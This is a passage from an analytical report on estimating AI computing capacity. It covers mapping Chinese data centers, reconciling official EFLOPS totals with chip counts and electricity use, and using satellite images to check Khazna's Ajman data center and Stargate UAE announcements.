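- 186,000 × 1.5 kilowatts = 279 MW of IT power
- 279 MW × 1.2 = about 335 MW of total facility power

This leaves 55 to 185 MW for storage and ordinary cloud servers. If the mapper's site estimates add up to much more than 520 MW, at least one is too high or describes a building that isn't running.

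### Misleading names and hidden halls

Gui'an, in Guizhou, is better documented than Zhongwei, but its documents can mislead in more ways. In a review of the soil conservation plan for the Southern Energy Big Data Center, PowerChina's Guiyang institute (2025) gives the center's coordinates to a hundredth of an arcsecond. The institute also notes that the first phase changed considerably after officials had approved an earlier version, so old plans may not match the building.

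Another Gui'an project, the Multilateral Supercomputing Base, consists of three office buildings, an underground garage, roads and landscaping, according to the technical review of its soil conservation plan. Someone who relied on the name alone would have recorded it in a database as a supercomputing site.

A mapper could also miss a data center that is built underground. Guiyang Daily (2025) describes Tencent's Gui'an site as China's first cave data center. Satellite images don't show halls inside a hill, so the mapper would have to rely on entrances, outside equipment and power lines. Huawei's nearby campus is easier to find because Huawei Cloud's *Environmental Impact Report Form* (2024) covers a dedicated 220-kilovolt substation and names the plot where the substation will stand.

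### Why rack counts don't measure AI capacity

Power per rack varies. In 2021, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization approved a series of data centers with 3,000 racks and 18 MW each, or 6 kilowatts per rack. Its 2023 list has the same numbers but calls the racks "standard racks", which are officially 2.5 kilowatts each. Using that figure would give 7.5 MW per data center instead of 18. At China Unicom's Zhongwei campus, power per cabinet has risen from 2.5 kilowatts to more than 70, so one new cabinet can use as much power as 28 old ones.

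Even a correct power figure doesn't show what the servers do. China Telecom's park in Gui'an had grown to 15 buildings by November 2025 but had only 10,000 P of AI computing capacity, according to Guiyang Evening News (2025). That equals about 10,000 H100s if the newspaper counts in 16-bit formats. Epoch AI estimates that a single building at Huawei's Horinger campus has 19,000 H100e. By contrast, Zhongwei has less than 2% of China's standard racks but 8% of its reported AI computing capacity.

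Many western sites mainly store data or run ordinary cloud services, as Tao (2025) notes in *China's AI compute centers*. Some Chinese analysts have therefore called the program "Eastern Data Western Storage". One reason is the cost of moving data. Hanso reports that a private one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can make up 75% of the total cost of some computing tasks.

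### What the clusters leave out

A search limited to the ten clusters would miss many large sites. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all in the east, were the top three provinces in a 2025 ranking by CAICT, a government research institute. In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, Irene and Nick use this ranking to argue that most new capacity goes to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. They cite an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400 MW AI data center, which leaves little reason to move far away for cheap power.

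The title overstates the case. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia came fourth and fifth in the same ranking, and the west has grown quickly since. Ningxia wasn't in CAICT's top ten, but by early 2026 local officials ranked it seventh in the country for AI computing, according to Zhang. The title's point about location still matters for mapping. The sites on Shanghai's lists are in districts such as Pudong and Minhang, while the city's part of the cluster is in Qingpu. Shanxi province has no cluster, but it has the large computing center whose substation the Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau approved.

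The program has also expanded beyond its own list of clusters. Ningxia's current plan covers the regional capital, Yinchuan, as well as Zhongwei, according to Yinchuan's *Computing Industry Development Plan* (2025). The list is a good place to start a search, but a mapper who finds sites only in the listed clusters has probably not searched enough elsewhere.

### Who gains from a big number

Local officials have good reasons to report large projects. In January 2026 Gansu's governor promised the provincial legislature that Qingyang would have more than 150,000 P by the end of the year. The city had just reported passing 100,000 P, its target for 2025. It may have met the target, but officials who announce a goal publicly will want to count everything that could help reach it.

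Zhongwei's target of 800,000 P by 2027 is harder to believe, and Hanso thinks it is unfeasible. Even if the city kept doubling its capacity every year, it would have only 520,000 P at the end of 2027.

Cities can also count capacity located elsewhere. Chongqing aims for 100,000 P of "schedulable" AI computing by 2027, and its plan includes support for computing bases in Xinjiang (Chongqing Municipal Government, 2026). If Xinjiang counts the same servers, adding the two regions' totals would count them twice.

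Hohhot also sets aside 128 million yuan a year to support computing and AI, according to Lian. Tao reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer large data centers electricity subsidies of up to 50% if they use Chinese chips. Companies have another motive, because a computing project can raise their share price. The general manager of a financial leasing company said many listed companies never intended to build anything, according to ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*.

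Zhongwei now rewards data center builders only once they have found customers and installed the equipment, to discourage them from building empty shells. A subsidy payment there would therefore be better evidence of a working data center than an investment approval.

### How much stands empty

Western China had half-empty data centers before the program began. A planner at the State Information Center told Yang and He (2022) that filling them was one of the program's original aims. A 2021 national plan set a target of 60% utilization.

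In China, utilization usually means the share of racks in use, as defined in an official glossary of data center terms. It doesn't measure how hard the chips are working. By this measure, the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters were only 34 to 41% full, according to May 2025 figures that Hanso cites from a Beijing industry association.

The state-run *Science and Technology Daily* described a worse case, an AI computing center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city that it didn't name. Fewer than half the center's racks were in use, and the installed servers ran at less than 30% of their capacity, according to Irene and Nick. If both figures are right, and all the racks are similar, the center was using less than 15% of the capacity it would have with every rack in use. The center's annual operating costs of about 30 million yuan suggest it is fairly small, so it may not be typical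 of large campuses.

A low figure can also mean that a data center is still filling up. State Power Investment Corporation, an energy company, has 1,450 racks in Gui'an. In November 2025, 35% of them were in use, and the company expected to reach 70% by the end of 2026. Because it was filling the racks with systems from server rooms it was closing at its regional offices, these percentages are weak evidence about demand for AI.

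Demand for AI has grown since then. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) used in China each day rose more than 1,400-fold in two years, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026). The need for chips has grown much less, because newer chips and software process more tokens per second. But there are signs of the change in Zhongwei, where China Unicom's data center has moved from mainly storing data to a mix of storage and AI, a company manager told China Daily.

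The doubling of Zhongwei's electricity load doesn't prove that its empty racks have filled up, because the number of racks was doubling every year too. A rough calculation helps:

- 230,000 racks × 2.5 kilowatts = 575 MW of IT power if every rack were full
- 313.5 MW / 1.2 = about 261 MW of IT power in use
- 261 / 575 = 45%

If full racks draw 60 to 80% of their maximum, about 57 to 76% of the racks were in use. However, the rack count is from December and the load is from May. If the city kept adding racks at the same pace, it had about 307,000 by May, and the range falls to 43 to 57%. Both ranges are higher than the 34 to 41% reported in 2025, though many racks would still be empty. The 76% that Epoch AI assumed for Huawei's Horinger campus matches the highest of these estimates for Zhongwei.

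## China's national compute total: official figures against chip counts

We need a national total to tell how much compute a site-by-site count misses. By Epoch AI's estimates, the campuses in Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100e. China's official figures imply about 2.6 million H100e nationwide in September 2026, 11 times as much. Chip sales provide a second estimate of the national total, and electricity use provides a much rougher third.

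### The official figures

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regularly announces how much "intelligent computing", meaning AI computing, China has. Its vice minister said the total was 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025 China Computing Power Conference* (2025). Five days after that statement, Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, gave a figure of 780,000 petaflops (780 EFLOPS), according to China Daily (2025).

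Liu gave the figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 in a speech on March 23, 2026. Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China's AI surge* (2026) identifies the event as the China Development Forum. The administration's annual report gives the same number, according to the Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power as digital integration gains pace* (2026). The figure is therefore genuine, and it is part of a longer series.

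| End of | AI computing (EFLOPS) | Rise in the quarter | Equivalent H100s at 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | | 0.76 million |
| June 2025 | 788 | 40 | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 266 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | 2.62 million |

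The March figures come from the Digital China Summit (2025) and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors* (2026) gives the September 2026 total, 2,592, and its growth of 146% over the year. Dividing that total by 2.46 gives the value for September 2025.

### Why the total doubled in six months

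The market research firm IDC (2025) had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025. The official total was more than 50% higher, and by September 2026 it had nearly reached the 2,782 EFLOPS that IDC expected for 2028. IDC could have underestimated demand, so the gap alone isn't suspicious. It is stranger that two thirds of the increase between June and December 2025 came in the last three months, and that growth then slowed.

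The increase over those six months equals about 811,000 H100s. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had ever sold at 499,000 H100 equivalents and all the chips smuggled into China in 2025 at 312,000, which together also come to 811,000. Other Chinese chips and H20s bought before April 2025 could also have gone into service in that period. So the increase is possible, but operators would have had to install a very large share of China's chips in half a year.

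Some of the increase may come from servers that were already running but entered the total only as monitoring improved. *China Builds More Than 100,000 High-Quality Datasets* (Gao, 2025) reports that the national monitoring platform covered only 857 EFLOPS at the end of December 2025. That is at most 54% of the official total, so officials must have used other reports or estimates for the rest. *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) reports that by September 2026 MIIT announced it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide.

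The ministry also seems to have changed its method once before. It reported 90 EFLOPS of AI computing for the end of 2024, according to the Fujian government (2025), and 748 three months later, a larger increase than anyone could have achieved by installing chips in that time. The earlier figure fits the state's plan for 2025, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, which called for more than 300 EFLOPS in total, 35% of it for AI, or about 105 EFLOPS. The ministry may have switched from counting 32-bit speeds to counting 16-bit speeds, which are several times higher on AI chips.

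Comparing 2024 with 2025 is therefore meaningless unless both numbers use the same method. The series is internally consistent from June 2025 on. MIIT reported growth of 177% for the year to June 2026, and dividing the June 2026 total of 2,185 by 2.77 gives 789, almost exactly the number published a year earlier. This rules out a change of number format within the year, unless MIIT overlooked it, but the growth could still include existing servers that were gradually discovered.

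### 16-bit or 8-bit

An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit formats and 1.98 in 8-bit formats. The official total for the end of 2025 could therefore mean two very different numbers of chips:

- At 16-bit speed: 1,590,000 petaflops / 0.99 = about 1.6 million H100s
- At 8-bit speed: 1,590,000 petaflops / 1.98 = about 0.8 million H100s

The first is almost certainly right. The newspaper of China's National Bureau of Statistics labels the June 2026 total "FP16" (16-bit), and the growth rate ties that total to the 788 EFLOPS of June 2025. The December 2025 figure fits the trend between them.

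The H100e is an 8-bit unit, but dividing a 16-bit total by the H100's 16-bit speed also gives a reasonable estimate in H100e, because most AI chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit formats. Dividing a 16-bit total by the H100's 8-bit speed instead gives about half the correct figure. Xinjiang once advertised 24,000 petaflops of computing power, which press reports converted to about 12,000 H100s using the 8-bit speed. If Xinjiang's officials counted in 16-bit formats, as MIIT does, that capacity equals about 24,000 H100s.

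Some operators may also be reporting "sparse" speeds, which would inflate their contributions to the national total by another factor of two. Nvidia and some other manufacturers advertise these speeds alongside the standard ones. Sparse speeds are twice as high but apply only when a model has zeros in the right places.

### Counting the chips

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk in April 2026, instead added up every chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented.

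| How China gets the chips | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Only the first three rows, about 1.8 million H100e, could appear on a map of China. The rented chips are in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Adding China's 2.8 million to a separate total for Malaysia would count many of the rented chips twice.

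The estimate for legal purchases is the most reliable, since the sellers are public companies. It includes nearly 1.5 million H20s, but these provide only 224,000 H100e. About 116,000 H800s provide more than half as much, because the H800 calculates as fast as an H100. American rules allowed the H800's sale to China until October 2023.

Huawei accounts for 77% of the computing capacity from Chinese manufacturers, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip division comes next with 470,000 chips, which add only 70,500 H100e. For a few smaller companies the count stops in mid-2025, so it probably misses some recent sales. The count also includes chips that have since broken or are still in a warehouse.

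ChinaTalk's chip count supports the 16-bit reading of the official total. Under that reading, China had 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 88% of ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. The 8-bit reading would account for less than half of the chips.

Legal purchases and Chinese chips add up to only 1.37 million H100e. If both the chip count and the official total are right, the official total must include about 240,000 H100e from other sources. These could include smuggled chips, whose owners may report their capacity without naming the model, or gaming cards and older processors, which ChinaTalk leaves out.

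### Smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk's smuggling figure combines estimates for two years. For 2024, it uses the estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and counts each chip as an H100. But about a third of those chips were probably older A100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e. The 2025 estimate of 312,000 H100e comes from a simulation that is sensitive to single news stories. Its median was 240,000 until prosecutors accused people at the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware.

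Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods:

- The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, nearly 300,000 H100e in all, and scales them up on the assumption that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The median is 530,000.
- The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each one handles. The median is 700,000.

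Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine tenths of the documented allegations. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million reached China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but nobody has shown that they are. If a court cleared the Supermicro defendants, or if Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the first method would lose a large part of its basis.

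Using Epoch AI's number instead of ChinaTalk's raises the total inside China from 1.8 to about 2.0 million H100e. Smuggled chips are a particular problem for a site map. Epoch AI assumes Huawei chips or H20s at all three campuses in Inner Mongolia and Hebei, so these estimates don't assign any smuggled chips to a location.

Rented chips are even harder to count. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known projects, such as a large ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the true number probably near the bottom. This uncertainty matters a lot for export controls, but it doesn't change the number of chips to find in China.

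### Working backward from demand

ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, who started from what Chinese AI companies do with their chips. Corvino's calculation for ChinaTalk has three steps:

- Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other uses keep about 237,000 H100e busy at any time. If chips installed for this work are busy 55% of the time, companies need 237,000 / 0.55 = about 431,000.
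- Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Chips used for training are available for 2,336 hours a year, so companies need another 128,000, for a total of about 559,000.
- If only 20% of China's whole stock is in use, the stock is 559,000 / 0.20 = 2.8 million.

This almost exactly matches the chip count, and the two authors didn't share their results until both had finished. But the agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% utilization figure comes from conversations and from ranges others had proposed. The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. If the people Corvino talked to got their sense of utilization by comparing workloads with known chip sales, the estimate isn't independent of the chip count.

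The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 559,000 already includes chips waiting for work. The number running is 237,000 for serving models plus an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing the total of 271,000 by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published result.

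Official usage data, by contrast, suggest a higher total. China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026). A ChinaTalk reader calculated that this would take 7.3 million H100e, which is correct if each H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, the rate Corvino uses for business customers. China can't have had that many running, so the rate must be far too low for the average token. Many tokens belong to prompts, which chips process much faster than answers, and small models need far less computing than large ones. For the 237,000 H100e to handle all 140 trillion tokens, the average rate would have to be about 31 times as high.

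So demand-side evidence can't narrow the range much. It makes a total of only a few hundred thousand H100e in China unlikely, but chip sales had already ruled that out.

### What electricity use can show

According to a widely repeated figure, Chinese data centers used 22.9 billion kilowatt-hours (22.9 TWh) in the first quarter of 2026. Over the quarter's 2,160 hours, that is an average of 10.6 GW for all computing, AI or not.

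The number comes from the National Energy Administration, which released it for the "internet data service sector", according to Xinhua's *China's power use up 5.2% in Q1* (2026). Some reports mistakenly credit it to the China Electricity Council, an industry association that comments on the same statistics. In July, council official Wu Liqiang noted that the sector had used nearly as much electricity in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's Power Use Rises as AI, High-tech Industries Drive Demand* (2026).

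The label matters because the sector does not match the country's data centers. Xinhua reported that in five southern provinces, electricity use by internet data services grew 55.1% in the first three quarters of 2026, while use by several hundred monitored data centers grew 26.8%. Data centers that belong to banks, telecom operators or factories probably appear under other sectors.

The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that data centers use about 2% of China's electricity, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). In the first half of 2026, that share would have been about 102 TWh, or an average of 23.5 GW. This is roughly twice the 49.4 TWh that the sector used.

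Rack numbers support the higher figure. China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, and 71.4% of the country's racks were in use in June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). If the racks in use draw 70% of their maximum, and the average PUE is the 1.42 that MIIT reported for mid-2025, then:

- 13.73 million × 2.5 kilowatts × 0.714 × 0.70 × 1.42 = about 24 GW

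The chips in ChinaTalk's count would need much less power. The 650,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about 1 GW of IT power at Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts each. The other 3.8 million or so legally bought and Chinese-made chips would take about 3 GW if each needed as much as Epoch AI assumes for an H20. The smuggled chips would add at most 0.8 GW. With a peak PUE of 1.4 and an average load of 70%, all these chips would draw about 4.6 GW on average.

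That is 43% of the sector's average power in early 2026, or about 20% of Wood Mackenzie's total for all data centers. Both shares are plausible, so the chip count is consistent with the power figures. This is a weak check, though, because twice as many chips would still fit within the sector's average power, with little left over for ordinary computing.

Electricity says more about the sudden rise in late 2025. The sector's average power can be worked out from the published totals and growth rates:

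- September 2025: about 10.1 GW
- January to March 2026: 10.6 GW
- April to June 2026: 12.1 GW
- September 2026: 13.6 GW

The 536 EFLOPS added in the last quarter of 2025 would need about 1.1 GW of IT power at 500 H100e per megawatt, which is close to Epoch AI's ratio for sites with 910Cs. But the sector's average power was only about 0.5 GW higher in early 2026 than in September, and then rose by 3 GW over the next six months or so. The small initial rise fits the idea that some of the added capacity already existed and officials only counted it in late 2025. It doesn't prove this, because cooling takes less electricity in winter and new servers may have stood idle at first.

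By October 2026, the sector's electricity use was growing by 34.7% a year, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026), while AI computing had grown by 146% in the year to September. Both rates can be right, because AI uses only part of the electricity and newer chips do more calculations per watt.

### Finding the gaps in a map

MIIT also counts AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 chips each, a figure that mappers can check directly. There were 52 in June 2026, according to CCTV News. If Epoch AI's assumptions are right, the campuses in Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei have roughly 490,000 chips between them, and all three would qualify. Unless MIIT counts single buildings as facilities, a map that shows only these three is missing at least 49 large sites.

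Provincial totals can help show where to look for data centers that haven't been mapped yet. Guizhou had more than 150 EFLOPS of computing at the end of 2025, over 90% of it for AI, according to China Daily (2026). That is at least 135 EFLOPS of AI computing, or about 137,000 H100e if the province counts in 16-bit formats. Jiangsu had 65.5 EFLOPS of AI computing and 284 data centers of all kinds, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). A mapper can subtract the capacity of the sites already found in each province from its total and search first where the remainder is largest.

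A remainder that is negative or implausibly small, as in Ulanqab, suggests that a site estimate is too high. But a small remainder doesn't prove that a map is complete, because an overestimate of one site's capacity can offset the capacity of several sites the mapper missed.

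## Khazna's Ajman data center: checking announcements against free images

Mappers can compare site estimates with official totals in China, but in the UAE they often have little besides developers' announcements and satellite images. Khazna, the largest data center developer in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a 100 MW AI data center in the emirate of Ajman in October 2024. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements about the site with eight free satellite images from May 2024 to November 2025, two from Sentinel-2 and six from Google Earth. The study gives the site's coordinates, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

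| Khazna's statement | Date of statement | Images that test it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders have broken ground | October 2024 | October 14 and November 16, 2024 | True |
| The site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | October 2024 | August 22 and November 13, 2025 | False |
| The steel structures are complete | April 2025 | April 3 to August 22, 2025 | False, unless the phrase has an unusual meaning |
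| The initial phase will be complete in December 2026 | April 2025 | November 13, 2025 | Plausible, but not yet settled |

### Two dates in one press release

Khazna's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024) describes 20 data halls of 5 MW each. It also gives two conflicting schedules. Construction was "on track to be completed in 15 months", which would be January 2026, but the data center was due to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Readers could have noticed this on the day of the announcement, without satellite images. The earlier date wasn't a typing error, because Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Alnaqbi, repeated it in an interview with Cabral for *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* (2024).

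The 15 months may have begun before the announcement. An image from May 3, 2024 shows two fenced yards with vehicles and building materials. *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, a commercial profile by Jain, says Khazna broke ground that month, which would put the end of the 15 months in August 2025. But the profile gives no source for this and elsewhere puts the start of construction in October. The yards could also have served a housing development just east of the site.

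The claim about breaking ground is well supported. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14 shows the outline of the site and a dark brown line inside it, which the Federation of American Scientists interpreted as disturbed soil. A sharper Google Earth image from November 16 shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road. However, the claim is weak evidence of progress, since an outline and part of a road were enough to make it true.

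EtihadWE, the state-owned utility that will supply most of the electricity, also posted the announcement, as *Khazna announces the UAE’s first AI-optimised data center* (2024). Its page isn't a second source for the 100 MW because it only repeats the developer's figures, whereas the Memphis utility published its own figures for xAI's substations. EtihadWE has a power station northwest of the site, but a white roof hides its equipment from above.

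### What were the "steel structures"?

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced two new data centers in Abu Dhabi and said the steel structures at Ajman were "now complete" (TradeArabia, *Khazna breaks ground on two data centre facilities in Abu Dhabi*).

An image from April 3 shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations. Large areas at the eastern end were still bare ground. The Federation of American Scientists concludes from this that the statement was wrong, but the image was taken 18 days before the statement, and a large crew can do a lot of work in that time.

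The later images are more convincing. On May 28 and June 10, a paler material that looks like concrete slabs partly covered a dark base layer, probably asphalt or a waterproof membrane. By August 22, thin metal frames stood on much of the foundation, but the easternmost part had none. If "steel structures" means the frame of the building, Khazna announced its completion at least four months too early.

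The study has no image between April 3 and May 28. Sentinel-2 images from late April could probably narrow the gap. They can't show steel, but they should show whether the eastern end was still bare ground.

Khazna may also have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges. The phrase could refer to one section of the building, or to steel parts made elsewhere. The second reading has some precedent with Laing O'Rourke, the contractor building Ajman. Its *Khazna Data Centres* describes two earlier projects for which it made pipework and equipment modules off site, using 200 tonnes of steel. If similar modules were in a factory in April 2025, Khazna's statement would be true, but an analyst could learn nothing from it about the building. This is only a guess, and most readers would take the phrase to mean the frame.

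Trade publications repeated the claim, and MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* attributed it to Khazna. Jain's timeline puts the completion of the steel in "early-mid 2026", which is about a year after Khazna announced it and doesn't match the images either.

### From cleared ground to a working data center

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages. For each stage, the table adds what an analyst can look for and when it appeared at Ajman.

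| Stage | What to look for | Image needed | At Ajman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare or disturbed ground | Sentinel-2 | By October 2024 |
| Data hall planning | Outline of the site and its roads | Sentinel-2 for the outline, sharper for details | October to November 2024 |
| Foundation work | Dark base layer, then pale slabs | Sentinel-2 for large changes, sharper for the layers | Under way in April 2025, still exposed in places in August |
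| Steel framing | Thin metal frames and their shadows | High-resolution | Unfinished in August 2025 |
| Roofing | A large, even surface | Sentinel-2 | Well advanced in November 2025 |
| Cladding (outer wall panels) | Closed walls | High-resolution, taken at an angle | Not dated |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | Chillers, generators, substations | High-resolution | Not dated |
| Commissioning (testing before use) | Turning fans, water vapor | High-resolution | Not dated |

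Sentinel-2's ten-meter pixels work well for the early stages of construction because the site is so large. Khazna gives its size as 100,000 square meters. If that is the area on the ground, the site covers 1,000 pixels, so clearing, concrete and roofing each change many of them. Steel framing is harder to see because each beam is far narrower than a pixel and its color blends with the slab underneath.

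Google Earth's images are sharp enough to show the frame, but they can be months apart. In the Ajman study, the longest gap between images during construction is 138 days, from November 2024 to April 2025, which is long enough to miss a whole stage.

The stages also overlap. In August 2025, steel was up in some parts of the Ajman building while the foundation in the east was still exposed. An analyst who looked only at the most advanced part would have overestimated the building's progress. The order of the stages can vary too. VNET's buildings in Ulanqab had chillers before they had finished roofs.

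Sentinel-2 becomes much less useful once the roof is on. Most of the remaining work is indoors or involves equipment smaller than a pixel, so the image from November 13, 2025 can't show whether any chillers had arrived.

Even an official opening may cover only part of a site. Laing O'Rourke (2025) describes a 45 MW campus that it is building in Abu Dhabi for another company, Pure Data Centres. Laing O'Rourke finished testing on February 24, 2025, and three days later the campus became "operational" with one completed data hall. The central office building wasn't due until May. If Khazna used "operational" in the same way, it could declare Ajman operational with a single 5 MW hall, or 5% of the planned capacity.

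### How far the date moved

The April 2025 statement also moved the completion date to December 2026, 15 months after the end of the third quarter of 2025. It described the project as "quickly progressing" and didn't mention a delay. The new date applies only to the "initial project phase", but the original date covered the whole data center, so the full delay could be longer. Jain puts the first phase at 30 MW, again without a source.

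There were good reasons to doubt the original date, which was less than a year after the announcement. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Counting from October 2024, that gives a range of April 2026 to April 2027, which includes December 2026. Even the fastest of the gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks need just over a year from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Those sites are much larger than Ajman, but their developers also have more experience with large projects. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* notes that nobody had yet built a data center of 100 MW or more in the UAE. The data center that Khazna opened in Abu Dhabi in February 2024 had 31.8 MW, less than a third of Ajman's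 planned capacity.

Khazna's other recent dates have slipped by less. Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* reports that the company originally planned to open AUH4, one of the two new sites, in mid-2026. By April 2025, the opening had slipped about six months, to December 2026. The first 200 MW of Khazna's much larger Abu Dhabi campus were due in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that in September 2026 the company said it "remains on track" for the fourth quarter.

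All three dates moved later, but three projects by one developer are too few to calculate a standard correction for announced dates. DLA Piper's *Data Centres* (2025), a law firm's briefing on construction in the Middle East, lists delays as a typical problem, along with design changes and labor constraints.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies may focus more on marketing when a project starts and give more realistic dates later. That could explain the delay at Ajman, but so could an honest plan that went wrong, and images can show only that a building is late, not why. Khazna's press release is stronger evidence that the promise was unrealistic, because its 15-month construction schedule, counted from the announcement, ended after the promised opening.

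### The site in late 2026

The Ajman data center was probably still unfinished in late November 2026. In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) expected it to open by the second half of 2026, and Jain still listed it as under construction at the end of April. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 23, 2026, gives a due date of December 2026. Epoch AI also uses Ajman's progress to estimate when Khazna's Abu Dhabi buildings will open, so another delay at Ajman would be a reason to recheck that forecast.

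These later reports are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the December date originally came from Khazna and none of them describes a new image of Ajman. The last image in the Federation of American Scientists' study is more than a year old. It is consistent with a December 2026 opening, since the builders had 13 months left to finish the roof, close the walls and install the equipment, but it can't show whether they did.

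The US-Iran war, which began in February 2026, could have slowed the work. MEED's *War casts shadow over UAE construction boom* (2026) reports that construction in the UAE largely continued during the war's first weeks, except at a few sites in high-risk areas, though builders expected higher costs. Khazna's September statement was about the Abu Dhabi campus, so it provides little evidence about Ajman.

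For now, a map should list Ajman as under construction, with 100 MW announced and no confirmed operating capacity.

### Where the 100 MW comes from

The satellite study confirms that a very large building is going up in Ajman. It doesn't test the 100 MW, which comes from Khazna.

Uptime Institute's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents* describes the 100 MW as IT load, so at a peak PUE of 1.4 the whole facility would need about 140 MW. Uptime certifies data centers for reliability, but this certificate, from February 2026, covers only the design. Jain's profile is unclear about this, saying in one place that the facility itself "has achieved Tier-III certification". Uptime has a separate certificate for finished buildings, which 22 of Khazna's 30 data centers have. If Ajman received one, that would be good evidence that the building was complete.

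An analyst could test the power figure once the outdoor cooling equipment is installed. The chips will be liquid-cooled, but their heat still has to leave the building. Epoch AI's cooling model usually estimates IT power to within a factor of 1.4, so it should give roughly 71 to 140 MW for a 100 MW site and 21 to 42 MW for a 30 MW first phase. These ranges don't overlap, so one good image could probably show which capacity figure is closer.

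Older images might also give a rough idea of capacity. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that pictures of an open foundation can show where the rows of racks will go. The study didn't try this at Ajman, but the Google Earth images from April to August 2025 would be the ones to check.

The chips are harder to determine. 100 MW of IT power would support about 120,000 H100e if the chips are B200s, as in the earlier worked example, but only about 82,000 if they are H100s. Khazna also says the site will handle AI and cloud work, so some halls may contain few AI chips.

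Heat could show whether the data center is running. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 meters. A building the size of Ajman's would cover about 8,000 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists expects such images could show warm roofs, chillers and substations, but it didn't test this in its study.

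## Stargate UAE: testing an announced gigawatt campus

Khazna is also building Stargate UAE, a much larger site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025 and plan to bring to 1 GW. Epoch AI projects that it will have 1,000 MW of IT power and about 2.02 million H100e in early 2028, 25 times the computing capacity of the operating part of Huawei's Horinger campus. On November 23, 2026, Epoch AI still put the site's current capacity at zero.

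### One campus, three sizes

Press reports give the project's size as 5 GW, 1 GW or 200 MW. Each smaller figure is part of the next larger one, so adding them would count the same capacity more than once.

| Project | Planned capacity | Builder | Operators and users | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
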